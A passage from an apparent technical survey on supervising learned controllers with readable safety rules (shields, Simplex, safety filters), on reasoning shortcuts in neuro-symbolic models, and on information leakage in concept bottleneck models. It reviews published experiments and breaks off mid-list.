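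"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" reports tests of shields in four simulated settings. A small car learning to drive round a block was still hitting walls at the end of training without a shield. With a shield, it never hit a wall and learned faster. Controllers for a simulated water tank found the best policy with or without a shield, but considerably sooner with one. In two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured squares in a set order, only the unshielded versions finished with negative rewards. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing learning performance.

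The Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learned controller saw only the screen. The assumption that the supervisor knows the true state therefore held by design, an advantage few real supervisors have.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep upright, and on a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. No supervised controller violated a safety constraint, whereas the unsupervised ones did so during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

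Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task and needed fewer interventions than projection. Adding a penalty for corrections improved both methods, and the penalised controllers earned more than the average unsupervised one. Crediting the reward to the executed action rather than the proposed one helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a replacement is often far from anything the controller would have proposed, and some algorithms can learn only from their own current behaviour.

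A penalty doesn't always help. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only version to find the shortest path had no penalty and let the robot submit three ranked proposals at each step. The versions with penalties settled on worse paths. With a penalty, the controller learns to maximise the task reward minus the penalties for corrections, so it may avoid a good route only because the route runs close to a limit. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty that happened to suit their tasks, but they warn that the penalty may need careful tuning for other tasks.

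### Removing or changing the supervisor

Alshiekh and colleagues state that a shield which corrects actions has to stay on after training. If the controller receives the full reward for a corrected proposal, unsafe proposals can easily become part of its best policy. Punishing such proposals makes them less likely but does not guarantee they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues did not test their trained controllers with the shield off, so their experiments do not measure how much worse the controllers would have been without it.

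The opposite change is better documented. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained one controller for a small Crazyflie drone without a safety filter and another with one, then flew both with the filter on. The first followed its reference path poorly because it kept interacting with the filter, which it had not encountered in training. The second flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. They also report that training with the filter reduced chatter. They repeat a warning from earlier work that a controller may depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but they don't regard this as a problem as long as the filter stays on.

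A more recent theoretical result is more encouraging. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a suitable filter eventually does as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, even if it has no information about the filter. The proof requires that the filter prevent all violations while restricting the controller as little as possible, and that the rules of the environment not change over time. It does not limit how long the training takes.

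This is compatible with the drone's poor flight, because the theorem covers a controller that trains and operates in the same filtered environment, while the drone's first controller trained in one environment and flew in another. To a learning algorithm, a fixed filter is part of the environment, like gravity or friction. Alshiekh and colleagues had already used this argument in 2017, on the condition that the shield's way of choosing replacements stays constant. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the controller then learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. However, its filter isn't a readable supervisor, because it is built from a learned safety estimate and a learned fallback.

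When a controller has been trained with its supervisor active, engineers can retrain the controller without rechecking the supervisor, but they should repeat the performance tests if they change the supervisor. For example, if they tighten a braking threshold after an incident, the Simplex proof may still apply, but the controller now operates in an environment it did not train in. It may brake more jerkily or get stuck in new places. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the supervisor was in place during training as well as which one was running on the day under review.

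A controller that relies on its supervisor is also less safe while the supervisor is on, unless the supervisor is perfect. Suppose the supervisor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Such a failure would occur about once in 100,000 hours if the controller needs the supervisor once in 100 hours, but about once in 100 hours if the controller needs it ten times an hour. The supervisor is identical in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. Developers can measure how often a controller triggers its supervisor, and Krasowski and colleagues report that lower intervention rates often went together with higher rewards.

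### A left turn across traffic

Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, studied this kind of dependence in a driving simulator. Their car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that has right of way, at a junction with no traffic light to protect the turn. A neural network controls only the accelerator. A readable rule estimates when each car will reach the point where their paths cross, and if there isn't enough time to go first, it brakes so that the car stops before that point. The network can therefore make the car brake hard only by triggering the rule.

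The researchers trained the network twice with the supervisor on. In the first version, training deducted 25 points for every time step in which the rule braked. In the runs they present, this network either passed in front of the other car or slowed enough to let it through, and the rule never had to brake. The second network was trained without this deduction. When it had to give way, it relied on the rule to stop the car, which made the ride less comfortable and wasted energy.

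No collision occurred in either case, so the two networks would have scored the same on a test that counted only collisions. Aksjonov and Kyrki plotted only a few runs, with one oncoming car, and gave no failure rates. Their simulator supplied the exact position and speed of both cars, so the experiment did not test the rule with faulty perception.

The written description of the rule appears to reverse a comparison. It has the car brake when the stopping distance is smaller than the distance to the crossing point, which is when braking is not yet necessary. The program presumably makes the comparison correctly. A reader can spot this mistake in a minute without running the simulator, but could not find a similar one in the network by reading its weights.

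### Two Simplex systems on real hardware

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks in simulation and then tested them on physical machines under supervision. The monitor and the fallback controller run in an isolated part of the on-board computer, so a crash or cyber-attack affecting the network should not reach them.

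The first machine is a pendulum that must balance upright on a motor-driven arm. The monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and the arm. Below 1, the fallback controller can still recover the balance. When the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over, and it returns control to the network only when the index drops to 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching. In the test that Nesti and colleagues describe, someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it further towards falling, and the fallback caught it and later returned control.

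The monitor skips the prediction step of the Simplex loop and checks only the machine's current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and because the problem never occurred in their experiments. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, and the limit was 4. They also expected their estimate of the recoverable region to be cautious, and simulations with slightly altered physical parameters supported this. The monitor can detect a late answer from the network and switch to the fallback, but each such switch gives up the performance the network is meant to provide.

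The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives itself along a corridor about 20 m long. Its supervisor measures distances with a laser scanner, without any learned component. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the supervisor limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until an operator confirms that it may continue. In an undisturbed run, the rover, whose network could request at most 1 m/s, reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

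In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave between the walls, probably because the network had not been trained at that speed. The supervisor slowed the rover several times, and it still arrived without stopping.

The result is reassuring, but the supervisor's design depended partly on the network. Nesti and colleagues had kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 m/s, which the attack removed. The zones ahead of the rover did not depend on that limit, since they had tested them at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. If a later developer installed a faster network without knowing about this dependence, the side zones would stay the same size without the speed limit that had helped justify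 them. Each part would still work as designed, so a resulting collision with a wall would come from an interaction hazard.

### Searching for failures between functions

All of these experiments test situations that their designers thought of. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) instead had a program search for dangerous situations. They tested two versions of an industrial self-driving system that combined several driving functions. Such functions can conflict, like the telephone features in the previous section. For example, cruise control may request more speed to close a gap just as pedestrian protection requests braking.

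The search program generates scenarios, simulates them, scores how close each comes to a failure caused by such a conflict, and varies the most promising ones. It found more than twice as many of these failures as searches guided by standard measures. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures were real faults that their own analysis of the functions had missed.

Later work has moved some of this effort from testing to operation. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that predicts whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement. In one simulated case, an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 5 m of the centreline, and a learned model estimates its distance from the line using camera images. The monitor uses the model's recent outputs, the aircraft's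 actual deviation and conditions such as cloud cover to forecast a range of possible deviations, and relies on the pessimistic end of that range. Of the four forecasting models compared, a Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately.

The monitor doesn't need access to the internals of the model it watches, which is useful when a supplier keeps them secret. But the forecaster is also a deep neural network, so an auditor who asks why the monitor raised no alarm faces the same difficulty as with the original model. This design therefore gives up readability, which is the usual reason for adding a supervisor.

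### When a repair makes the whole worse

Sharifi and colleagues also give a reason not to judge a system by its components' errors. If a car's detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, the car may still keep a safe distance, making the mistake harmless. A more accurate component can also cause harm, as in the earlier example of the rule with the wrong brake delay.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes the captioning system from the previous section, whose captions could get worse after researchers corrected its list of objects. The researchers' general method was to correct one component's output by hand to see what a repair would achieve before anyone built it.

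The same test is easy to run in a driving simulator, which already stores the true position of every object. Engineers can replace a learned distance estimate with the true distance and rerun the same journeys. If the car then triggers its supervisor more often, the controller has probably adapted to the errors in the old estimate and needs retraining before engineers install a better distance estimator.

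### From simulated failures to rates in service

Simulation can establish that a combination of learned controller and rule-based supervisor can fail, and under which conditions, but not how often those conditions occur on real roads. If a search program finds 40 failures in 1,000 scenarios, the failure rate in service cannot be read as 4 percent, because the program deliberately searches for scenarios that cause failures. To calculate a rate per kilometre, engineers would need data from vehicles in service on how often each of the 40 situations arises in traffic.

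Failure-free runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. If 1,000 independent simulated turns produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only if the simulated turns resemble real ones in their mix of weather, traffic and sensor faults.

Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real machines, because engineers can use a simple model with an allowance for disturbances and check recorded behaviour against it. This is a reasonable way to support a safety proof, but the rare combinations of conditions that matter most are the least likely to have been recorded.

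## Experiments on learned perception feeding readable rules

Most of the simulated supervisors in the previous section received exact positions and speeds. On a real road, a learned model often has to estimate them. Researchers study a simple version of this setup called a neuro-symbolic predictor, in which a neural network estimates concepts and fixed rules turn them into a decision. In their experiments, the networks often learned the wrong concepts, and the predictors still made the right decisions.

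### How the network learns its concepts

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a network that takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise go. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

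During training, developers usually supply only the image and the correct decision, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The training algorithm adjusts the network, but not the rules, until the decisions are correct. No step checks whether the output that developers named "pedestrian" corresponds to pedestrians in the images, as they hope it does.

Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rules. The decisions are right on all training images if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in them. The intended mapping is α(g) = g, and any other mapping that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) prove in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that the number of mappings that meet the condition equals the number of deterministic solutions with the best possible training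 score. The proof assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that the rules give one decision for each combination of concepts. More images of the same kind cannot remove a shortcut, because it already scores as well in training as the intended mapping.

### Counting the shortcuts in a driving rule

Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible situations. Suppose all four occur in training. The network must report "neither" when the road is clear, because only that report leads to "go". In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings produce the correct action, but only one is intended. The other 26 include a mapping that swaps pedestrians and red lights, and one that reports "red light only" whenever the car has to stop.

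Marconato and colleagues then imagine the same network in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, so its rule is "stop only for pedestrians". The table shows which reports lead to the correct decision under each rule.

| True situation | Reports that work in the car | Reports that also work in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Red light only |
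| Pedestrian only | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Pedestrian only, both |
| Both | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Pedestrian only, both |

The right-hand column allows 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings, so 23 of the 27 fail in at least one situation. Fifteen of these make the ambulance drive on when a pedestrian is in front of it, because they report "red light only" in one or both of the situations with a pedestrian. The other eight only make it stop unnecessarily at some red lights. Three of the four working mappings are shortcuts that misreport the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. They would cause trouble only under a rule that depends on the light in those situations.

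These counts show that perfect decisions in the car are weak evidence that the network is safe in the ambulance. They are not probabilities, since nothing suggests that training picks each of the 27 mappings equally often. A collision in the ambulance would be an interaction hazard, because the network met the only standard its developers set and the ambulance rule is correct as written.

Gaps in the training data worsen the problem. If no training image shows a pedestrian without a red light, the network may output anything in that situation, and the number of mappings rises to 1 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. Under nine of them, the network outputs "neither" for a pedestrian at a green light, so even the original car drives on.

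### What trained networks learned

Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of joining a network to rules. DeepProbLog calculates the decision from the concepts and the rules, so it cannot output a decision that breaks the rules. Semantic Loss penalises the network during training when its concepts and its decision contradict the rules. Logic Tensor Networks apply the rules to degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

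In the simplest task, the system had to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1. The network received the true bits directly, so the task required no perception. The researchers collected 30 networks with near-optimal scores for each method, and all of them had learned wrong concepts. In another task, the system added two handwritten digits. Training covered every pair of digits, but 83 to 100 percent of the networks learned wrong concepts, depending on the method. The wrong concepts disappeared in both tasks when the researchers built the network so that each concept could depend only on its own bit or digit.

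This fix was not enough when training covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits, because a network can misread digits and still get sums right. In a smaller example where the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6 still gets the first sum right. With the 16 pairs, Semantic Loss had an F1 score of 99 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items found.

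Later experiments found the same gap on other tasks. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) examined how confident the networks were in their wrong concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of tasks, including computer-generated traffic scenes. The table gives results for DeepProbLog without any remedy.

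| Task | Source | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 even or odd pairs | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | 85 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits from 0 to 4, selected pairs | Marconato and colleagues, 2024 | at least 90 (accuracy) | about 43 (accuracy) |
| Finding a shared pattern in coloured shapes | Bortolotti and colleagues | 87 | 25 |
| Choosing actions from real dashcam images | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | 71 | 39 |
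| Choosing actions from generated traffic scenes | Bortolotti and colleagues | 80 | 49 |

The dashcam task, BDD-OIA, is the closest to real driving. It has 16,082 training images, 21 concepts such as "red light" and "obstacle", and four actions: go forward, stop, turn left and turn right. A decision score of 71 is far from perfect, so some of the wrong concepts must be ordinary mistakes. But for some actions the network output the same set of concepts whatever the scene contained, even on its training images, which a shortcut would cause but scattered mistakes would not.

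Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the ambulance idea on the generated scenes by changing the rules to let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's decision score fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. A plain neural network, which has no rules to edit, fell from 93 to 47, so readable rules did help by comparison. But a network built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, had the smallest drop, from 90 to 81. Its measured concepts were no better than the others', although the method for extracting them is noisy. Performance dropped when the rules changed, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of each drop came from shortcuts.

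### Which rules leave room for shortcuts

Because the rules are readable, engineers can look for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program, countrss, that counts the shortcuts for a given set of rules and training examples. For the parity of three bits, it finds 24 shortcuts when the training examples cover every combination and 192 when there is only one example. It works on every task in their collection except BDD-OIA, the only one with real driving images.

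In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that deciding whether rules allow only one assignment of concepts to a network's outputs is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large rule sets. Their program finds alternative assignments and adds constraints to remove them. In their small example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two pairs of outputs to add up to 3 each. Eight assignments of the four digits satisfy these rules, and fixing one output at 1 leaves two. The paper gives four, which is correct only if two outputs may stand for the same digit. Their theory focuses on one-to-one assignments, so it leaves out a network that calls both pedestrians and red lights "red light", though their program can list such cases too.

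Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of relabelling the concepts that leave every rule satisfied. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that their definition only works if all concepts share one set of values, whereas real tasks mix colours, shapes and yes-or-no detectors. On one benchmark, their definition, when forced to fit, failed to explain 91 percent of the pairs of alternative solutions, while Xu's version, which lets each concept have its own values, explained all of them. But Xu's version explains almost none of the alternatives under the BDD-OIA driving rules, and it doesn't explain the confusion of pedestrians with red lights.

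Xu's analysis of those rules is more useful to an engineer. One of the 21 concepts follows from four others, which leaves 20 independent concepts and 1,048,576 combinations. Xu's counts add up to 1,024,000 combinations, or 98 percent, that lead to "stop". A training label of "stop" therefore gives very little information about what is in the image. Many combinations are physically impossible, such as a light that is red and green at once, but after Xu excluded these, every action still had many possible explanations.

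One concept, "follow" (following the traffic ahead), never affects the decision. The rules allow the car to go if the light is green, if it can follow traffic or if the road is clear. But whenever the other rules don't require a stop, the road is already clear, so the value of "follow" makes no difference. A network can therefore report any value for it without being penalized in training. Xu needed a computer proof to show that "follow" has no effect, because a person reading the rule would see it listed as a reason to go.

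A rule can permit a shortcut that training never produces. Xu trained networks on digit arithmetic, with ten runs per task, and all 94 shortcuts occurred where the product of two digits was zero. If one digit is 0, the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, every shortcut moved to the cases involving 7. Twelve other results also allowed shortcuts, but the networks learned none of them. The driving rule also lets one fact make another irrelevant, since the traffic light doesn't matter once a pedestrian is present. Xu's result suggests checking concepts first in images where one fact settles the decision.

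### What an audit can miss

An auditor can read the rule "stop if pedestrian or red light", confirm that it is right, and check on thousands of test images that the car stops when it should. Both checks can pass even if the network reports every pedestrian as a red light. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the logged reason would then be "red light". As Marconato and colleagues point out, such an explanation correctly describes how the rules reached the decision but doesn't reflect the image.

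Formal verification has the same gap. An engineer might use a program to prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" output is on. If the network never turns that output on, the proof succeeds trivially, whether or not the car stops for pedestrians on the road.

The network's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. On the task with digits from 0 to 4, Marconato and colleagues measured the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. For DeepProbLog, this gap was 2 percentage points for the sums but 69 for the digits. An auditor who checked only the calibration of the sums would have found almost nothing wrong.

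The missing check, comparing reported concepts with what the images show, can take much less work than labelling a whole training set. Suppose the network misreports at least a fifth of all images that show a pedestrian and no red light. An auditor who checks 14 such images, chosen at random, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the network reports "red light" in most of the errors, a shortcut is more likely than random mistakes.

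The auditor needs access to the concept outputs, which a supplier may keep secret, and has to choose the test situations carefully, because a random sample of ordinary traffic may contain few pedestrians without a red light nearby. Nobody can check all of the million combinations in BDD-OIA, so the auditor has to focus on concepts that the rules treat alike and on those that a planned rule change will start to treat differently.

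### What the remedies cost

The driving example shows how far each remedy can narrow the choice. All the rows assume that training covers all four situations.

| What the developers add | Mappings left | Mappings that fail in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 23 |
| Labels for both concepts, only on images with a pedestrian and no red light | 9 | 7 |
| A requirement to report different situations differently | 6 | 4 |
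| Pedestrian labels in all four situations | 4 | 0 |
| The ambulance's decisions as a second training task | 4 | 0 |
| Labels for both concepts in all four situations | 1 | 0 |
| Separate detectors, each unaffected by the other concept | 1 | 0 |

Separate detectors are hard to build for street scenes. Two handwritten digits come as two images, so a developer can process them separately, but a pedestrian and a traffic light share one image. A pedestrian detector that sees the whole image can also respond to the light. Even separate detectors need varied training data. If every training image with a pedestrian also has a red light, the system can make every training decision correctly with a pedestrian detector that never responds.

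**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. Takemura and colleagues show that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternative mappings. In the driving example, fully labelling one image for each of the three "stop" situations reduces 27 mappings to 9, then 3, then 1. So few labels are enough only if the network assigns the same concepts to all images of a situation, which real networks don't do.

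Labelling all 21 concepts in the BDD-OIA training images takes about 338,000 yes-or-no answers. When Marconato and colleagues used the concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 39 to about 60, and its decision score fell from 71 to 68. The labels barely helped for left turns, because annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent when they were present, and the network learned to predict that they were absent. Partial labelling also left large errors. Bortolotti and colleagues labelled nine safety-relevant concepts in about 700 generated scenes for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then applies a learned linear formula to them. The model scored 61 on concepts and 60 on decisions.

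**Several tasks that share concepts** can replace some of these labels. In one of the 2023 experiments, a network learned from only three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits when trained on sums alone, 38 when trained on products alone, and 99.8 when trained on both. The other two methods also reached at least 98 when trained on both. A misreading of the digits that preserves their sum usually changes their product.

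This remedy requires finding suitable tasks and collecting correct decisions for them. In the driving example, it saves no work, because the correct decisions for "stop only for pedestrians" are themselves pedestrian labels. The remedy is more attractive when a company already has decisions for several tasks. It protects only against confusions that at least one of the tasks exposes, so a later rule may still reveal a new one.

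**Uncertainty over concepts** means making a network's output show when the network can't determine which mapping is right. The BEARS method trains several networks one after another, rewarder each for making the right decisions and for assigning different concepts from the earlier networks. Suppose one network labels every pedestrian and every red light "red light", and another labels them all "pedestrian". Averaging their concept predictions gives each concept a probability of 50 percent, while both networks still stop the car. A single network that treats its concepts as independent can't represent this, because 50 percent for each would give "stop" a probability of only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent.

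On the task with digits from 0 to 4, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's gap between confidence and accuracy from 69 to 37 points. On BDD-OIA, the gap fell from 84 to 58 points. The networks remain badly overconfident on both tasks. The experiments used 5 to 10 networks, and training time grows in proportion to their number.

Knowing that a concept is uncertain doesn't reveal its correct value. An ambulance that detects a pedestrian with 50 percent probability at every red light must either stop each time, which defeats the purpose of its special rule, or risk hitting somebody. The rules also have to use the probability, because the extra networks achieve nothing if the connection passes on only "yes" or "no", as in the pedestrian detector example in the first section.

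Uncertainty is perhaps most useful for deciding what to label. In a test with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels where BEARS was least certain. Concept accuracy passed 90 percent after 50 requests, but levelled off at around 75 percent when the requests were chosen at random. Choosing by DeepProbLog's own confidence worked no better than choosing at random.

### Does ordinary labelling already solve the problem?

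Carmakers might reply that they train pedestrian detectors on images in which people have marked the pedestrians, not on decisions to stop or go. If these labels are correct and cover every relevant situation, only one mapping remains possible in the driving example. The detector can still make ordinary errors, but developers can measure these directly by comparing its output with the labels.

This reply is largely right for common objects in a design with separate detectors. The evidence for shortcuts comes mostly from systems that learn concepts from decisions alone. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, and add that shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is accurate decisions under the rules used in training. The low concept scores above therefore do not show that cars on the road commonly mistake pedestrians for red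 lights.

The reply is weaker for concepts that are rare or hard to label. Annotators can agree on where a pedestrian is more easily than on whether an adjacent lane is safe to enter, and the faulty left-turn labels in BDD-OIA show the effect of getting such judgements wrong. Labels also have to be updated when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues describe a car whose developers add the concept "stop sign" and a rule to stop for it. If the developers then retrain the network only on decisions, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same concept, since the car stops for both.

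Developers may also attach readable rules to a network trained end to end on human driving, which learns mainly from what drivers did. If they trained its "pedestrian" output without pedestrian labels, they face the same problem as the researchers in these experiments, and good driving is no evidence that the output actually represents pedestrians.

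## Experiments on correcting a model through its readable part

Concept labels prevent most reasoning shortcuts and let people correct a model while it is in use. If the value called "pedestrian" tracks pedestrians, a person who notices an error in that value can overwrite it and expect a better decision. In experiments, the correction sometimes fails to improve the decision, even when the person is right and the network has learned the intended concept.

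### How a concept bottleneck model works

Most of these experiments use concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As in the previous section, a neural network estimates named concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". Here it gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. A learned label predictor, usually a weighted sum, replaces the fixed rules and turns these values into a decision, such as the species of a bird. Anyone can read the weights and recompute the decision from the values.

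Developers need training images for which people have recorded both the concepts and the right decision. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the recorded concepts rather than the network's output. In joint training, the algorithm trains both parts together, minimising the error in the decisions plus a weighted error in the concepts.

Concept correction replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, 1 for present or 0 for absent, and the label predictor then recomputes the decision. A radiologist could also enter a concept such as "bone spurs" before the model processes an X-ray. Decisions are supposed to improve with every true value a person enters. A person can't make corrections ten times a second in a moving car, so the method suits slower decisions such as diagnosis. Investigators can also rerun a past decision with one concept changed.

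### A true correction that causes a wrong decision

In an invented example, a model classifies photographs of skin lesions using two concepts, "irregular border" and "asymmetry". It classifies a lesion as malignant if border + 4 × (asymmetry − 0.75) exceeds 0.3. Two lesions are both asymmetric and both have a border value of 0.2, but one is large and malignant and the other is small and benign. Size is not one of the concepts, but the network outputs 0.9 for asymmetry when the lesion is large and 0.6 when it is small. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.5, so both count as correct recognition of asymmetry. The large lesion scores 0.8 and the small one −0.4, so the model classifies both correctly.

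A doctor now sees that the small lesion is asymmetric and sets asymmetry to 1. The score rises to 0.2 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.2, and the model classifies a benign lesion as malignant. The doctor's entry was true, but it overwrote the only number that encoded the lesion's size. Correcting the border as well doesn't help, because the score is still 1 when the border value is 0. Some researchers replace the 1 with a high value typical of the network's output. With 0.9, the score is 0.8, and the model still classifies the lesion as malignant.

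The extra information in the asymmetry value is leakage. The false alarm is an interaction hazard because the network passed its test, the formula was right for the values it was trained on, and the doctor made no mistake.

Joint training can reward leakage. Suppose half of all asymmetric lesions are like the large one and half like the small one, and training measures each error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the network outputs 1 for every asymmetric lesion, the concept error is zero, but the label predictor receives the same input for both kinds. It can then do no better than 50 percent for each, an average decision error of 0.69. If the network outputs 0.9 and 0.6 instead, the concept error rises to 0.31 and the decision error falls to 0.44 (using the standard logistic function to turn the score's distance from 0.3 into a probability).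 If the developers give the concept error half the weight of the decision error, the total falls from 0.69 to 0.59, so training favours the leak.

Independent training removes this incentive, because the label predictor receives only ones and zeros and can't learn to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. But the model then can't separate the two kinds of lesion at all. Independent training also gives lower accuracy on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that most of this research uses. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 70.8 percent for a jointly trained model and 63.9 percent for an independently trained one.

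Leakage can also mislead an investigator. The model would give a small malignant lesion the same score of −0.4 and miss the cancer because the lesion is small. An investigator who replays the case with asymmetry set to 1 gets "malignant" and may wrongly conclude that the network had underestimated the asymmetry.

### Measuring the extra information

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest loss of accuracy in real data. The experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes, with eight concepts. One concept, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the concepts don't distinguish these three. Even a classifier that receives all the true concepts gets only 60 percent of the pictures right.

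A standard concept bottleneck model scored 91.2 percent, but when Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent. At least 31 points of its accuracy therefore came from information that the concepts' names don't cover. The model had already predicted 96.7 percent of the concepts correctly, so most of the corrections only confirmed its predictions, as the doctor did with the small lesion.

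They define leakage as this surplus over what a classifier could achieve with the true concepts. The definition is easy to apply, but it cannot detect leakage when the concept list is complete. On CUB with 112 concepts, the true concepts determine the species, so no model can have a surplus. Even so, the standard model got worse after some corrections.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring information directly. Their measure is

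I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the right decision, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted ones, and H the uncertainty that remains. For the asymmetric lesions above, the true concepts leave it an even bet whether a lesion is malignant, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. The predicted values of 0.9 and 0.6 remove that uncertainty completely, so the leakage is 1 bit.

In practice, estimating both terms requires training two classifiers, one on the true concepts only and one on both sets of concepts. Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, most reliably with a decision-tree method called XGBoost. A few were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. The researchers made only a preliminary check on trained concept bottleneck models.

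A third measure, from *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), starts with the concepts least related to the decision. If the true values of "young" do little to predict whether a celebrity is a man, but the network's predicted values do a lot, the network has encoded other information in them. In the paper's illustration, that information is the name of a basketball team.

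None of these measures shows whether a correction will do harm. Suppose the lesion model keeps size in a separate, unnamed value, 1 for large and 0 for small, and calls a lesion malignant if border + asymmetry + 1.2 × size − 1.6 exceeds 0.3. With asymmetry at 1, the two lesions score 0.8 and −0.4, as before. This model carries as much information about size as the first version, but a doctor no longer erases it by setting asymmetry to 1.

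### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) bases its defence on designs of this second kind. He counts information in unnamed values as leakage too, and argues that most practical models need some leakage.

He argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labelling is costly and nobody can tell in advance which concepts a future task will require. A model that decides only by pure concepts can never use what its list leaves out, so developers must either accept lower accuracy or let extra information through. He cites surveys in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and concludes that models without leakage will seldom be useful.

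To show the drawback, he cut the CUB list from 112 concepts to 22. An independently trained model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 percent. Correcting the second model's concepts raised its accuracy further, and after several corrections it did better than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

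The result depends on how the developers train the model. Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong decisions made after all the concepts have been set to their true values. Without it, the same model hardly responded to corrections. The penalty is meant to bring about two conditions, which he calls sufficiency and localisation:

- The part of the model that a correction leaves alone contains everything the image reveals about the decision beyond the named concepts.
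- What the model uses about each concept sits in the value that a correction overwrites.

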